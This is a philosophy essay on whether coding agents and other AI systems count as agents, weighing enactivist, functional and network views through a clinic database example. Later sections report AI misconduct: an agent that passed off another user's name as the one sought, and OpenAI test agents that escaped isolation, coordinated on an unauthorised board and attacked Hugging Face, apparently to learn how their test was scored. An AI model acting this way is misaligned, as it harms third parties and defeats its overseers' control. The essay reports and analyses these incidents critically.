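Suppose an engineer at a clinic asks a coding agent to move the clinic's appointment program to a new database and to stop when the program's 400 automatic tests all pass. The agent lists the files, writes a plan, changes some code and runs the tests, and 31 fail. The error messages are added to the model's input, the model produces a correction, and the cycle continues for six hours. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes other common additions to this setup, such as notes that preserve information from earlier in the task, instructions for the model to criticise its own work, and further models that share or check the work.

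The checking matters because errors accumulate. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all n steps are correct is

pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 steps and a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its success rate rises to 99.8 per cent a step, and its chance of getting through 100 steps to about 82 per cent.

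Barandiaran and Almendros thought that language models were still far behind people on tests of this kind of work. But they also described progress so rapid that one well-known test, ARC-AGI, needed a harder version in March 2025 and a still harder one, aimed at agents, that July. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton count coding agents such as Claude Code among the most commercially mature AI agents and say that robots are still mostly in research and early deployment. Poor performance is therefore a weak reason to deny that software agents act, and the stronger objections concern what kind of thing they are.

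### If only animals act

Read and Szokolszky argue about living things, so any conclusion about machines has to be inferred from their premises. They hold that only animals are agents, so neither a language model with tools nor a robot is an agent in their sense, however well it performs. No existing machine would qualify even on the broader reading of "animal" that includes *E. coli*.

Read and Szokolszky's other premises would not exclude machines so easily. One is that the surroundings specify themselves to the animal and not the other way round. The same is true of a robot that steers around a chair by using the way the chair's image expands in its camera, since the chair picks up nothing about the robot. To deny that the robot perceives the chair, Read and Szokolszky would have to say that only living things perceive.

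The premise that agents initiate their behaviour doesn't settle the question either. The coding agent starts work because the engineer gives it a task, but a goalkeeper also dives because someone has kicked a ball. If initiating an action requires being able to refrain from it, we would need to know whether the coding agent could have left the database alone. This is hard to establish, as it was for the bacterium's tumbling.

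Read and Szokolszky's view therefore clearly implies that AI systems cannot be agents, but this conclusion depends almost entirely on restricting agency to animals. Anyone who doubts that restriction will want to know why being alive should matter for agency.

### Organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues from biology that an algorithm can imitate agency but not have it, because organisms differ from algorithms in three ways.

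The most basic difference is self-production, or autopoiesis, to which enactivists also appeal. An organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Jaeger does not think this requires thought or intention, so he counts a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent. He accepts that software can have purposes and choose between tasks without human intervention. But he thinks its goals always come from outside, so it works for a programmer or a company and never on its own behalf.

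Jaeger's second difference is embodiment. Engineers design computers to keep software as separate as possible from hardware, and the same program can run on many machines. In an organism, the code and the physical processes that use it are tightly integrated. He therefore thinks putting an algorithm into a robot would not make it an agent.

He also distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a chess game, every problem is well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out which problems matter before they can solve any. Jaeger holds that an algorithm's world consists only of its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on, so the algorithm can't deal with ambiguity or find a new way of looking at a problem.

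This last argument fits the coding agent badly. The engineer didn't specify whether to preserve an old fault that the clinic's receptionists rely on, and nobody listed in advance everything that might be relevant. Jaeger could reply that all of this reaches the model in a fixed format, but a fixed format doesn't make a problem well defined, just as writing a letter in a 26-character alphabet doesn't make its subject well defined. He could also say that the model only mimics an understanding of the problem, but then no performance could count as evidence against him, and the argument could no longer be used to predict what machines can't do.

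Software can be separated from hardware, but it isn't obvious why something that can be copied to another computer could not act. Jaeger's answer is that agency requires a circular organisation in which the parts of a system produce one another. Embodiment in his sense therefore matters because of self-production, and his case against artificial agents depends mainly on this requirement.

### The three conditions applied to ChatGPT

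Barandiaran was one of the enactivists who proposed in 2009 that an agent must be an individual, have norms of its own and regulate its exchanges with its environment. He and Almendros apply these conditions to ChatGPT one at a time.

They find that a language model fails the condition of individuality. It doesn't produce or repair itself, and it depends on people and equipment to keep it in existence. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program is running. Once training is over, processing a conversation doesn't change the model itself.

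Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT also fails the condition of normativity, because nothing threatens it if it does badly. During training, an algorithm adjusted it to reduce an error that engineers had defined. They add that it often doesn't notice a mistake until someone asks it to check, although it can then say what went wrong. They accept that its output has a purposeful structure, because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. But they think ChatGPT has no concern about whether it reaches a goal.

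Barandiaran and Almendros are less severe on the third condition, which they conclude language models only partially fail to meet. ChatGPT does nothing until it receives a prompt, and its response then follows from the prompt, with an element of chance. However, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly changes the conditions under which it continues. Barandiaran and Almendros think the additions engineers use to build agents strengthen this effect.

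To describe what such systems do, they distinguish an *operation*, which a machine carries out but someone else defines, from an *action*, which the agent itself defines. They use *task* for anything that can be either. In these terms, the coding agent completes the task of moving the clinic's program to a new database, but only a human programmer would perform an action by doing so.

Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that this conclusion depends on an embodied view of the mind. On a computational view, to think is to draw inferences from representations of the world, as when someone reads that it will rain and decides to take an umbrella. A language model can make the same inference and tell someone to take an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros say that someone who holds this view could comfortably call language models agents.

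### What tools and bodies change

Some of these objections apply more to a chatbot that only produces text than to the coding agent at the clinic. When 31 tests fail, the agent gets the error messages without anyone asking it to check its work. One could say the test program has prompted it, but people also learn of many of their mistakes from the results, as a potter does when the wall of a pot begins to wobble.

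The objection about memory is weaker too, because the agent can keep notes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without such notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories. They say he regains his agency by leaving himself photographs and written instructions. But he surely never lost all of it, since a man with amnesia who drives across town is still driving, whether or not he remembers why he set out. A lack of lasting memory may limit an agent's actions without preventing them.

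A tool-using agent is also less dependent on its prompt. The engineer at the clinic gives one instruction, and for the next six hours the model responds mostly to the results of its own earlier commands. It adjusts how it interacts with the files more flexibly than a bacterium adjusts how often it tumbles. If asymmetry were the only condition, there would be a strong case that the coding agent meets it.

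The objections about self-production and norms remain. The coding agent doesn't make or maintain itself, and it loses nothing if the clinic's program never works again. A robot has a body and acts directly on physical things, but the same two objections apply to it. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low looks a little like an animal seeking food, but an animal uses food to rebuild its body. The robot's parts come from a factory, and technicians replace them when they wear out.

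### Accounts that leave room for machines

Researchers who are willing to call machines agents usually start with what a system can do. Miehling and colleagues define *functional agency* as the ability to generate actions directed at an objective, represent how those actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its response to temperature is fixed. People meet all three conditions to a high degree, since they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and can replace a strategy that isn't working.

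We could test the coding agent by telling it that running the tests now also deletes patients' records. If it stopped running them and found another way to check its work, it would have adapted to a change in the action's effects. Miehling and colleagues rate a language model's grasp of outcomes as fairly low because the model relies on correlations in text. But an agent that can change one line of code and run the program again has at least some way to find out what its changes cause.

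Showing that a system has functional agency does not answer the enactivists, because they are concerned with a different ability. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency is autonomy about *means*, the ability to find a way to a given goal, and that autonomy about *ends* is a stronger condition. The coding agent clearly has some autonomy about means, but whether it has any about ends is the main point in dispute.

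Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, assigning expected value to possible behaviour, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They think these belong together because a system that has them all can pursue a goal over time in varied circumstances. A system can have them to a small degree. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is enough dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided we remember how limited it is. They contrast both with a speck of dust blown around the room by drafts, even if it happens to follow the same path.

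Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, also rejects a single scale of agency. He proposes five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The table gives his criteria, with examples, and applies them to the coding agent.

| Dimension | Minimal requirement | Dung's examples | Coding agent at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aims for certain states in many situations | All living things; a chess program | Yes: it returns to the failing tests until they pass |
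| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | All animals; a game-playing program | Doubtful: it waits for a task, then works for hours |
| Efficacy | Affects the world without someone else's help | All animals; some robots | Yes, on files and databases, while an engineer supervises |
| Planning | Has learned to value steps towards a later result | Scrub jays; systems trained by reward | Yes, if its training rewarded such steps |
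| Intentionality | Acts for reasons it can reflect on | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals | Open: it writes down reasons, but these may not explain its behaviour |

Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and even minimal efficacy, because it only produces text. Giving a system tools removes most of the limit on efficacy. Waiting for a prompt matters less than it seems to, because a soldier who marches only when ordered to is still acting. Dung himself regards people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, as agents who lack efficacy, so a low score on one dimension need not rule out agency.

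Dung's criterion for having a goal is also easy to meet. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says that a system has a goal in the minimal sense if attributing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator has none, because there is no state it keeps seeking. An enactivist would object that this defines goals by their usefulness to an observer. In response to a similar worry, Dung says that the patterns in a system's behaviour are objective, whether or not anyone is there to interpret them.

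Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold for agency as well as a profile. They argue that calling something an agent changes how we treat it. People whose cat likes pushing things off tables stop leaving mugs there, because they expect the cat to do it again but can't predict exactly when. They say we rely on machines but don't trust them as we trust a person who understands why something is wrong. If language models only resemble agents, we should keep safeguards in place and check their work.

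Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose that an agent's behaviour must depend on its own history, on the range of things it can do and on its environment, and that its actions must in turn change all three. An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing those it already has. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects. Single-celled organisms, the enactivists' simplest example of an agent, do not meet this standard, because their responses depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what each has learned. The standard does not require life or consciousness, so it leaves open the possibility of an artificial agent.

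They conclude that language models are not agents yet. The most promising case they find is a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT controlled characters who lived in a simulated town, remembered what had happened to them and made plans. They think one could argue that these characters were genuine agents inside the simulation, although the researchers who built them denied it. The characters also retrieved the wrong memories and invented events, so it is unclear how well the same design would work in an open world.

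The coding agent's status on this account depends on what happens after the job. If the clinic deletes the agent's notes, the next job begins with the same model and no history. But suppose the agent keeps its notes for six months and records that unreliable tests have repeatedly wasted its time. If it then starts repairing such tests in every project without being asked, it has something like a new goal that comes from its own experience. An identical copy at another clinic might have developed a different goal.

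Wong separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one. The first is whether a particular piece of behaviour is something a system does or something that happens to it. The second is whether the system can act at all. We can distinguish an output that a model learned to produce from one caused by a faulty circuit, but this doesn't make the model an agent, just as a washing machine isn't an agent because we can distinguish its spin cycle from someone kicking it.

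Wong thinks we need evidence about both a system's behaviour and its internal organisation to find out whether it can act at all. Behaviour alone misleads us, because people see agency even in geometric shapes moving around a screen. In one study, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. But if we look only at internal organisation, we risk requiring every agent to be built like the ones we already know.

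Wong suggests that researchers doubted ChatGPT's agency partly because it did badly on specific tests of reasoning, such as puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In people, general competence depends on more specific abilities, so the poor results made its fluent conversation look suspicious. But this evidence dates from 2024 at the latest, before rapid progress led to the two harder versions of the test. Wong's other reason for doubt is that nobody understands very well how training produces these models' abilities, which is a concern regardless of test scores.

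### Trained goals and evolved goals

Many of the objections concern where a system's goals come from. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny, as Jaeger does, that current AI systems have genuine agency, arguing that these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives.

"Pre-programmed" describes a thermostat better than a language model. A model starts training with random internal numbers, so its predictions of the next word are nonsense. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that came next and changes every number slightly to reduce the error. Later, people or other models rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. Engineers choose what to reward, but they don't write out the resulting behavior. For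 example, nobody had to write a rule telling the coding agent to look for the cause of a failed test before changing the code.

Still, the engineers chose the rewards, and the person at the clinic chose the task. Chai and Railton accept that people set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and plans. For example, the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its developers found that it played better as they removed human guidance. But people had chosen the game and decided what counted as winning.

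Like AI systems, animals didn't choose their first goals. Bacteria swim towards sugar because natural selection favoured those that did. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". Jaeger also says that an organism's goal-directed behaviour often results from evolution. If a goal had to originate in an individual to count as its own, animals would have no goals of their own.

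An animal can act on tendencies that people bred into it for their own purposes. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but when a sheepdog runs around a flock, the dog is doing the herding, and it may be very hard to stop. This counts against the reply that a coding agent differs from a bacterium because it serves its engineers' purposes, while natural selection has no purposes for a bacterium to serve.

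A better reply is that the sheepdog is alive. On this view, the part a goal plays in the system now matters more than where the goal came from. Barandiaran and Almendros think that animals and people continually shape themselves by acting, so that their habits come to form an identity with its own standards. A dog that herds every day becomes a different dog from one that lives in a flat, whereas the coding agent's model is the same after six hours of work as before.

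This difference is only partial. When engineers train a model by rewarding its outputs, those outputs help determine how the model changes, so its own activity affects it during training, if not afterwards. Wong thinks this kind of training makes a system appear to have its own goals in some sense, because it learns to value steps that lead to a later reward. Chai and Railton also mention newer methods that let a system adapt while it is working. Engineers do decide what counts as a reward, but animals such as puppies don't choose what they find rewarding either.

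If a model pursues something its makers didn't want, that alone is weak evidence that it has its own goal. Miehling and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent in a simulated workplace couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it gave another user that person's name. Nobody wanted this solution, but a thermostat with a misprinted dial may also keep a room at a temperature nobody wanted, and we wouldn't say that it prefers that temperature. The evidence would be stronger if a model pursued the same unwanted result in many different tasks, found new ways to reach it when people blocked the old ones, and continued after they tried to train it to stop.

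Whether a goal belongs to a system is also separate from whether the goal is good. Chai and Railton point out that millennia of selection favoured social abilities and emotions in humans, while AI agents learn from human data without having gone through similar selection. They conclude that giving such agents more autonomy is risky. The risk would remain, and perhaps be greater, if the agents' goals were entirely their own.

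The clearest difference between the sheepdog and the coding agent is that things can go well or badly for the dog. It gets hungry, tired and hurt, and it will die if it fails too often at looking after itself. As far as anyone can tell, nothing gets worse for the coding agent if the engineer cancels the job halfway through. Enactivists think that a system with nothing to lose can't have goals of its own. But self-maintenance may not be enough to produce goals even in a bacterium, and no one has yet shown that goals require it.

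Chai and Railton compare AI agents to corporations, which can pursue goals, follow or break rules and answer for what they do without having a single mind or any feelings. The comparison shows that we already accept some agents that aren't animals. It supports the case for AI agency less than it first appears to, because corporations can go bankrupt and include people who act.

An AI agent could face something similar. Suppose the coding agent had to pay for its own computing with what it earned from clinics, and the computer shut it down whenever the money ran out. Its continued existence would then depend on how well it worked. If it learned to turn down jobs that paid too little to keep it running, it would be regulating its exchanges with customers in a way that kept it going. Jaeger could still object that other people made its chips and generated its electricity. An enactivist would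 have to decide whether an agent must make its own parts or whether having to pay for them from its earnings is enough.

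## 2025 to 2026: whether AI agency is spread over model, software and people

The coding agent at the clinic consists of a language model, a harness that carries out its commands, computers in a data centre, and an engineer who sets the task and checks the result. Most researchers who ask whether it is an agent assume that agency is an intrinsic property that something in this arrangement either has or lacks. Some sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers reject that assumption and have proposed several ways of describing agency as spread over the whole arrangement.

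### Agency as something people ascribe

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency arises when people treat something as an agent and hold it to account. They deny that it is a property of a model, and they regard talk of "increasing agency" in AI as nonsensical. They want researchers to study when and why people treat a system as an agent instead of asking whether it really is one. In an experiment by Fabian Anicker and a colleague, some of the people who had talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

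Some of their evidence comes from grammar. In certain languages, "the boy" takes one ending in "the boy threw the rock" and another in "the boy fell". The anthropologist Alessandro Duranti studied Samoan, in which such endings can show whom a speaker regards as an agent. English speakers can more easily leave the agent out, as in "mistakes were made".

Timaite and Castelle adopt an account by the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A nurse giving an injection, for example, has flexibility because she controls her hand, has planned what the injection should achieve and expects the patient to flinch. She has accountability because her colleagues can praise or blame her, her licence entitles her to give injections, and a prescription obliges her to give this one.

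Timaite and Castelle then compared six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research, including the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook. All six required an agent to control its behaviour and direct it towards some result. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's also required an agent to anticipate how others would react. His was also the only one to mention any kind of accountability, since he expected agents to return favours.

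The comparison shows that AI researchers have used "agency" more narrowly than anthropologists do, but it doesn't show that the narrower use is a mistake. A cat that pushes mugs off tables acts and controls its behaviour, though nobody expects it to justify itself. People also hold others accountable for things they didn't do, as when a parent pays for a window that a child has broken.

Ascribing agency causes more trouble when people disagree about whether something is an agent. Researchers who test whether language models deceive often give a model a goal that deception would serve, then read its written reasoning as evidence of what it is trying to do. Timaite and Castelle object that these researchers have treated the model as an agent before the experiment begins. They conclude that language models are agents, but only *for* these researchers. This position is consistent, but it means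 they can't say the researchers are wrong, because if being an agent consists in being treated as one, nobody who treats a model as an agent can be mistaken about it.

Barandiaran and Almendros reject this approach, known as social relationism, because they think a convention about how to treat a system can't settle what the system is. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies have an incentive to present their products as agents, because the public may then blame the product instead of the company. That would be a problem only if the blame were misplaced, so they also seem to need a standard other than convention for judging which ascriptions of agency are better. Their account is more convincing as a theory of how people assign accountability than as a theory of which things are agents.

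### The network behind a model

Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, also rejects the search for properties inside an individual system. She draws on actor-network theory, the source of Malafouris's broad definition of an agent. Puzio points out that language models, though they may seem immaterial, take materials to produce, reach people through physical devices, and affect people's bodies. She wants to look beyond the individual user to a hidden network of workers, technology companies, and nonhuman environmental and technological agents.

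Barandiaran and Almendros describe much of the same network. A language model learns from Wikipedia, internet forums and open-source code, which many people wrote. Poorly paid workers sort the data and check the outputs, and the computers use a lot of energy. Barandiaran and Almendros say that these human and ecological contributions help constitute the model and are not just its surroundings. But they deny that the model is an agent, and they don't conclude that the network is one instead.

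Suppose a worker spent a year marking a model's answers as helpful or unhelpful. Her judgments affect how the coding agent now writes to the engineer at the clinic. She acted when she made them, but she isn't moving the clinic's program to a new database, just as the architect isn't climbing the stairs. Puzio's approach helps identify people like her, whom the software's users never see. But the argument from the potter's wheel doesn't show that the network as a whole edits the clinic's files, so that claim needs a further argument. Puzio writes of a plurality of agencies, so she may not be claiming that the network is a single agent. In that case, the network contains many agents, and we still have to ask which of them, if any, is editing the files.

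### Completing a person's intention

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models have changed human agency in a way that older tools did not. They describe ordinary writing as two loops. In one, the writer's hands, the keyboard, the screen and her eyes produce text with little deliberation. In the other, she reads what has appeared and changes whatever isn't quite what she meant. Both loops are centred on her. A language model that suggests the next words as she types becomes part of the first loop.

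Suppose a doctor is writing to a patient about a blood test. She types "Your results are", and the software offers "normal, and we don't need to see you again for a year". She had been about to write something similar, so she presses a key to accept it. The accepted words, along with her earlier letters, then influence the next suggestion. The text can seem to be hers although she didn't write it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this *midtended* agency, because it falls between forming an intention in one's head and storing thoughts in something passive, like Otto's notebook, which never suggested an address he hadn't written down.

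Her feeling that the text is hers is weak evidence, since people can feel that they have done things they haven't done. The suggestion may also have supplied part of what she intends. If she had no interval in mind, "a year" came from the software. A politician's speechwriter has a similar influence, though Barandiaran and Almendros count the speechwriter, unlike the model, as an agent. Midtended agency therefore still has a single agent, whose intentions come partly from outside her.

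Researchers could measure how much the software influences doctors by first asking them what interval they would choose, then having the software randomly suggest six months or a year. If a doctor's letters often matched the suggestion instead of her earlier answer, the software would be shaping her decisions. She would still send the letters herself, but she might have good reason to turn the suggestions off.

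The idea fits close collaboration much better than the coding agent. When an engineer accepts suggested code line by line, she can reject any line that isn't what she meant. When the agent works for six hours, she may read nothing until the end, which is closer to delegating the work than to writing it with help.

### People and models changing each other

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, considers how people and AI systems affect each other over longer periods. The "4E" approach treats cognition as embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted through activity, and extended into tools. Noller combines it with work by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues on human–AI coevolution. A system learns from data on people's choices, and what it then shows them affects their next choices.

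A simple model illustrates the process. Suppose a video service offers a viewer cooking videos and travel videos in equal numbers, and she is 1.5 times as likely to pick a given cooking video as a given travel video. In each later round, the service offers the two kinds in the proportions she chose in the round before. After n rounds, the ratio of cooking to travel among her choices is

1.5ⁿ.

Cooking videos make up 60 per cent of her choices in the first round, about 69 per cent in the second, 77 in the third and 84 in the fourth. Her taste hasn't changed, and nobody decided that she should watch mostly cooking videos. A scientist who studied only the viewer or only the service would miss the cause. Noller expects people's preferences to change too, which could strengthen the effect.

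Noller concludes that agency doesn't belong solely to the human or the machine, but emerges from their interaction. The feedback loop alone doesn't establish this, just as the history that earthworms share with their soil doesn't make the soil an agent. His own qualifications also count against it. He says that language models don't pursue ends of their own, and he compares them to architecture and public institutions, which affect what people can do without having purposes. In his account, then, people and machines together shape purposes that only the people have.

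Noller also cites Haraldsen's argument that digital tools often serve the economic interests of the companies that make them. The maker of Otto's paper notebook earns nothing extra if he spends all evening reading it, but a video company may earn more if a viewer stays up late. The goals of the people who run the company are then part of the loop too. The viewer is dealing with other agents through the software, which is different from sharing her agency with it.

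### The octopus's arm

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca compares AI systems to the arms of an octopus to argue that the systems aren't agents. He is replying to an influential 2004 account by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who counted a technology as an agent if it was interactive (it affects its environment and can be influenced by it), autonomous (it changes what it does without an outside stimulus) and adaptive (it adjusts its behaviour in light of earlier interactions).

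About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When the animal brings food to its mouth, the arm's own nerves determine where the arm bends. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for agency, but that the octopus, not the arm, fetches the food.

Figà-Talamanca thinks the arm lacks *functional unity*, the ability both to generate goals and to pursue them. A severed arm might make the same movement, but it would have no mouth to bring the food to, so an observer couldn't say whether it was fetching the food or merely inspecting it. Similarly, the software in a self-driving car calculates and changes the route, but he says this counts as driving only because a person wants to get somewhere.

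He therefore classifies AI systems as scaffolds, which are parts of the environment that people use to do or think things they otherwise couldn't. Unlike a ladder, they are *responsive*, meaning that they change their behaviour as circumstances change. They are also *contested*, because it is often unclear who controls them and whose interests they serve. A social media feed, for example, finds posts that a user may like while collecting information about her that the company can sell.

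The octopus is a good counterexample to Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but the comparison does less to show that AI systems aren't agents. The route software isn't part of the driver's body in the way an arm is part of the octopus's. Figà-Talamanca also fails to separate two reasons for denying that the arm acts. The first, that observers can't interpret its movements without looking at the whole animal, doesn't apply well to the coding agent, because a stranger reading its log could see that it was looking for the cause of a failed test. The second, that the arm has no goals of its own, does apply, but it raises again the dispute over whether an AI system could have any.

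Figà-Talamanca allows that several AI systems might one day coordinate so closely that they had functional unity as a group. The group would then be the agent, and its members would be like the arms.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI system to explore unfamiliar, game-like environments and work out what to do in them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of context management.

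A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time. As a game goes on, the record of earlier moves gets longer, and something has to determine which parts stay in the context in full, which are summarized and which are removed. A model that loses track of what it has already tried may try it again.

Nobody can divide the 99.9 per cent between model and harness, because neither can play without the other, just as nobody can divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the like-for-like one, which is sensible for comparing models because every model gets the same equipment. Someone deciding whether to buy the whole system might care more about the higher figure.

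So the combination is the right unit for studying performance, just as the ratio of riser to leg was the right unit for studying which stairs people can climb. That doesn't show that the harness shares in any agency. A short-sighted archer hits the target more often with her glasses on, but she is still the one shooting. A sceptic who thinks that nothing in the combination acts can also accept both scores, since an engine runs better with the right oil without being an agent.

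The harness is more plausibly part of an agent than the archer's glasses are, because the model can't make any move without a harness, while the archer can still shoot badly without her glasses. The model also depends on the selected record at every step, much as Otto depended on his notebook. If anything in this arrangement plays the game, the model and harness running together are a better candidate than the model alone. That would be one agent with more parts, and it would not make OpenAI's engineers joint players, although their design of the context management helps explain the score.

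Researchers could test how much the model and harness depend on each other by swapping the harness halfway through a game. If the system continued after a brief setback, the harness would be more like a replaceable tool. If it had to relearn the game from scratch, the first harness would have held something essential to how the system played. Either result would help show where the system's boundary lies, but not whether the system is an agent.

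### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its AI agents, a group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

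Each of these agents was an instance, a separate run with its own record of what it had done so far. The instances behaved differently, with about 500 not taking part, which is one reason to attribute the actions to individual instances. But nobody could explain what one instance did by studying it alone, because what it read on the board came from others. This is again a point about explanation, and it doesn't settle whether each instance acted under the influence of the rest or the group acted as a whole.

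The group would need more than communication to be an agent. If word spreads through a crowd that a side door is open, hundreds of people may go in without forming a single agent. The case for a group agent would be stronger if the instances divided the work, replaced members that had stopped, and changed a common plan when part of it failed. If each instance used information from the board to pursue its own score, the case would be weaker. The totals don't show which of these happened. They average about 58 messages and files per instance, but a few instances might have written most of them. Enactivists would add that the group did not maintain itself, because it existed only while OpenAI's computers were running.

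An instance and the group it belongs to may both be agents. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, points out that agents can be overlapping groups of individuals and organisations. In a boat race, each crew member rows, but it is the crew that wins. In the same way, an instance could have written a message while the group carried out the attack.

A third candidate is OpenAI's whole arrangement of staff, software, computers and test. OpenAI set the task and failed to keep the instances apart, so the attack was partly a result of what its staff did. It is less clear whether OpenAI *attacked* Hugging Face. If the instances' behaviour was just an effect of running the test, OpenAI broke into Hugging Face unintentionally, as the woman who turned on a light alerted a burglar. But if the instances acted, they broke in, and OpenAI created the conditions for it. Treating the whole arrangement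 as the agent therefore doesn't avoid the question of whether its parts are agents.

The timing of the discovery is awkward for the view that agency depends on ascription. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It would be strange to say that they became the attackers a week after the attack. Timaite and Castelle could reply that OpenAI had discovered only which programs caused the damage, and that a program becomes an agent when people hold it to account. But by that standard the programs may never have been agents, since OpenAI had to explain itself and they did not.

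The attack also doesn't fit the octopus comparison very well. Figà-Talamanca holds that an AI system's behaviour makes sense as action only in relation to the user who started it, as the arm's movement makes sense in relation to the octopus. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted this break-in, and METR explained it by what the agents were trying to find out. He could answer that the final goal, a high score, came from the people who designed the test. That may be true, but the instances seem to have arrived at the intermediate goal themselves.

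### Who answers for the damage

Neither calling the instances agents nor denying that they are would excuse OpenAI. An owner who leaves the gate open is responsible when the dog bites a visitor, and people who build a dam badly are responsible for the flood when it bursts, although only the dog has acted. In both cases responsibility depends on what people could have foreseen and prevented, and on what they owed to those who might get hurt. Courts can investigate this without first deciding whether a language model acts.

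The label could still do harm. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which companies escape liability because the law treats their AI agents as persons. Suppose the coding agent destroys the clinic's records and the repair costs £2 million. If the agent alone is liable and owns nothing, the clinic gets no compensation. Timaite and Castelle think legislators are unlikely to create such persons soon. They also cite legal scholars who argue that the existing rules of vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee, could cover AI agents. Research on robots suggests that the public may be hard to mislead about responsibility, because people tend to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot causes harm.

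Timaite and Castelle favour licensing, in which a public authority permits a system to do certain things and can withdraw the permission. California has granted and revoked such permission for driverless cars, and it also has rules on their insurance. A regulator could similarly allow coding agents to repair a clinic's software but not to open patients' files. Such a licence settles what a system may do and who pays for accidents, and it works equally well whether or not the system is an agent.

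Spreading agency over a network creates a different risk, because each person in the network can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Noller argues that responsibility can't lie only with the user or the designer, and must concern the whole ensemble of humans and AI. He wants to widen responsibility, but if 60 employees and 1,200 instances divided the blame for the attack equally, each employee would bear less than 0.1% of it.

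Responsibility doesn't have to divide like this. If two guards leave their posts and either could have stopped a theft by staying, neither can claim to be only half responsible. An ensemble can't pay compensation or redesign a test, so someone has to turn its responsibility into duties for particular people, such as the manager who approves a test and the engineer who monitors it. We may be able to identify them from Puzio's hidden network, but it also includes workers who labelled data and had no say in the test. To treat these workers fairly, we need to know who had the knowledge and power to prevent the damage, and a list of the network's members doesn't include that.

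### Whose interests would count

Agency may also affect what people owe to AI systems. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues consider whether an AI system could be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. A system might qualify because it is conscious or because it has what they call robust agency. Robust agency requires pursuing goals by means of states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps also reflecting on those states, which is much more than a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. They think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, though they don't claim that any existing ones are, and they urge AI companies to start assessing their systems for the relevant features.

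Such an assessment would depend on what counts as a single agent. Suppose a future test involved 1,200 instances that were each a robust agent, and that this was enough to give them interests. Ending the test might then affect 1,200 beings, or just one if only the group was a robust agent. If the model and harness together made up each agent, replacing the harness might end one agent and start another.

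Accounts that tie agency to accountability are little help in deciding whether AI systems have moral status. A newborn baby is a moral patient, although nobody holds her to account for anything. If moral status depended on people's willingness to *ascribe* agency, a being could lose its claim to decent treatment because those around it stopped seeing it as an agent. Noller prefers to ask how AI transforms human autonomy rather than debate AI's moral status in isolation. That priority is reasonable as long as AI systems have no interests of their own, but it can't establish that they have none.

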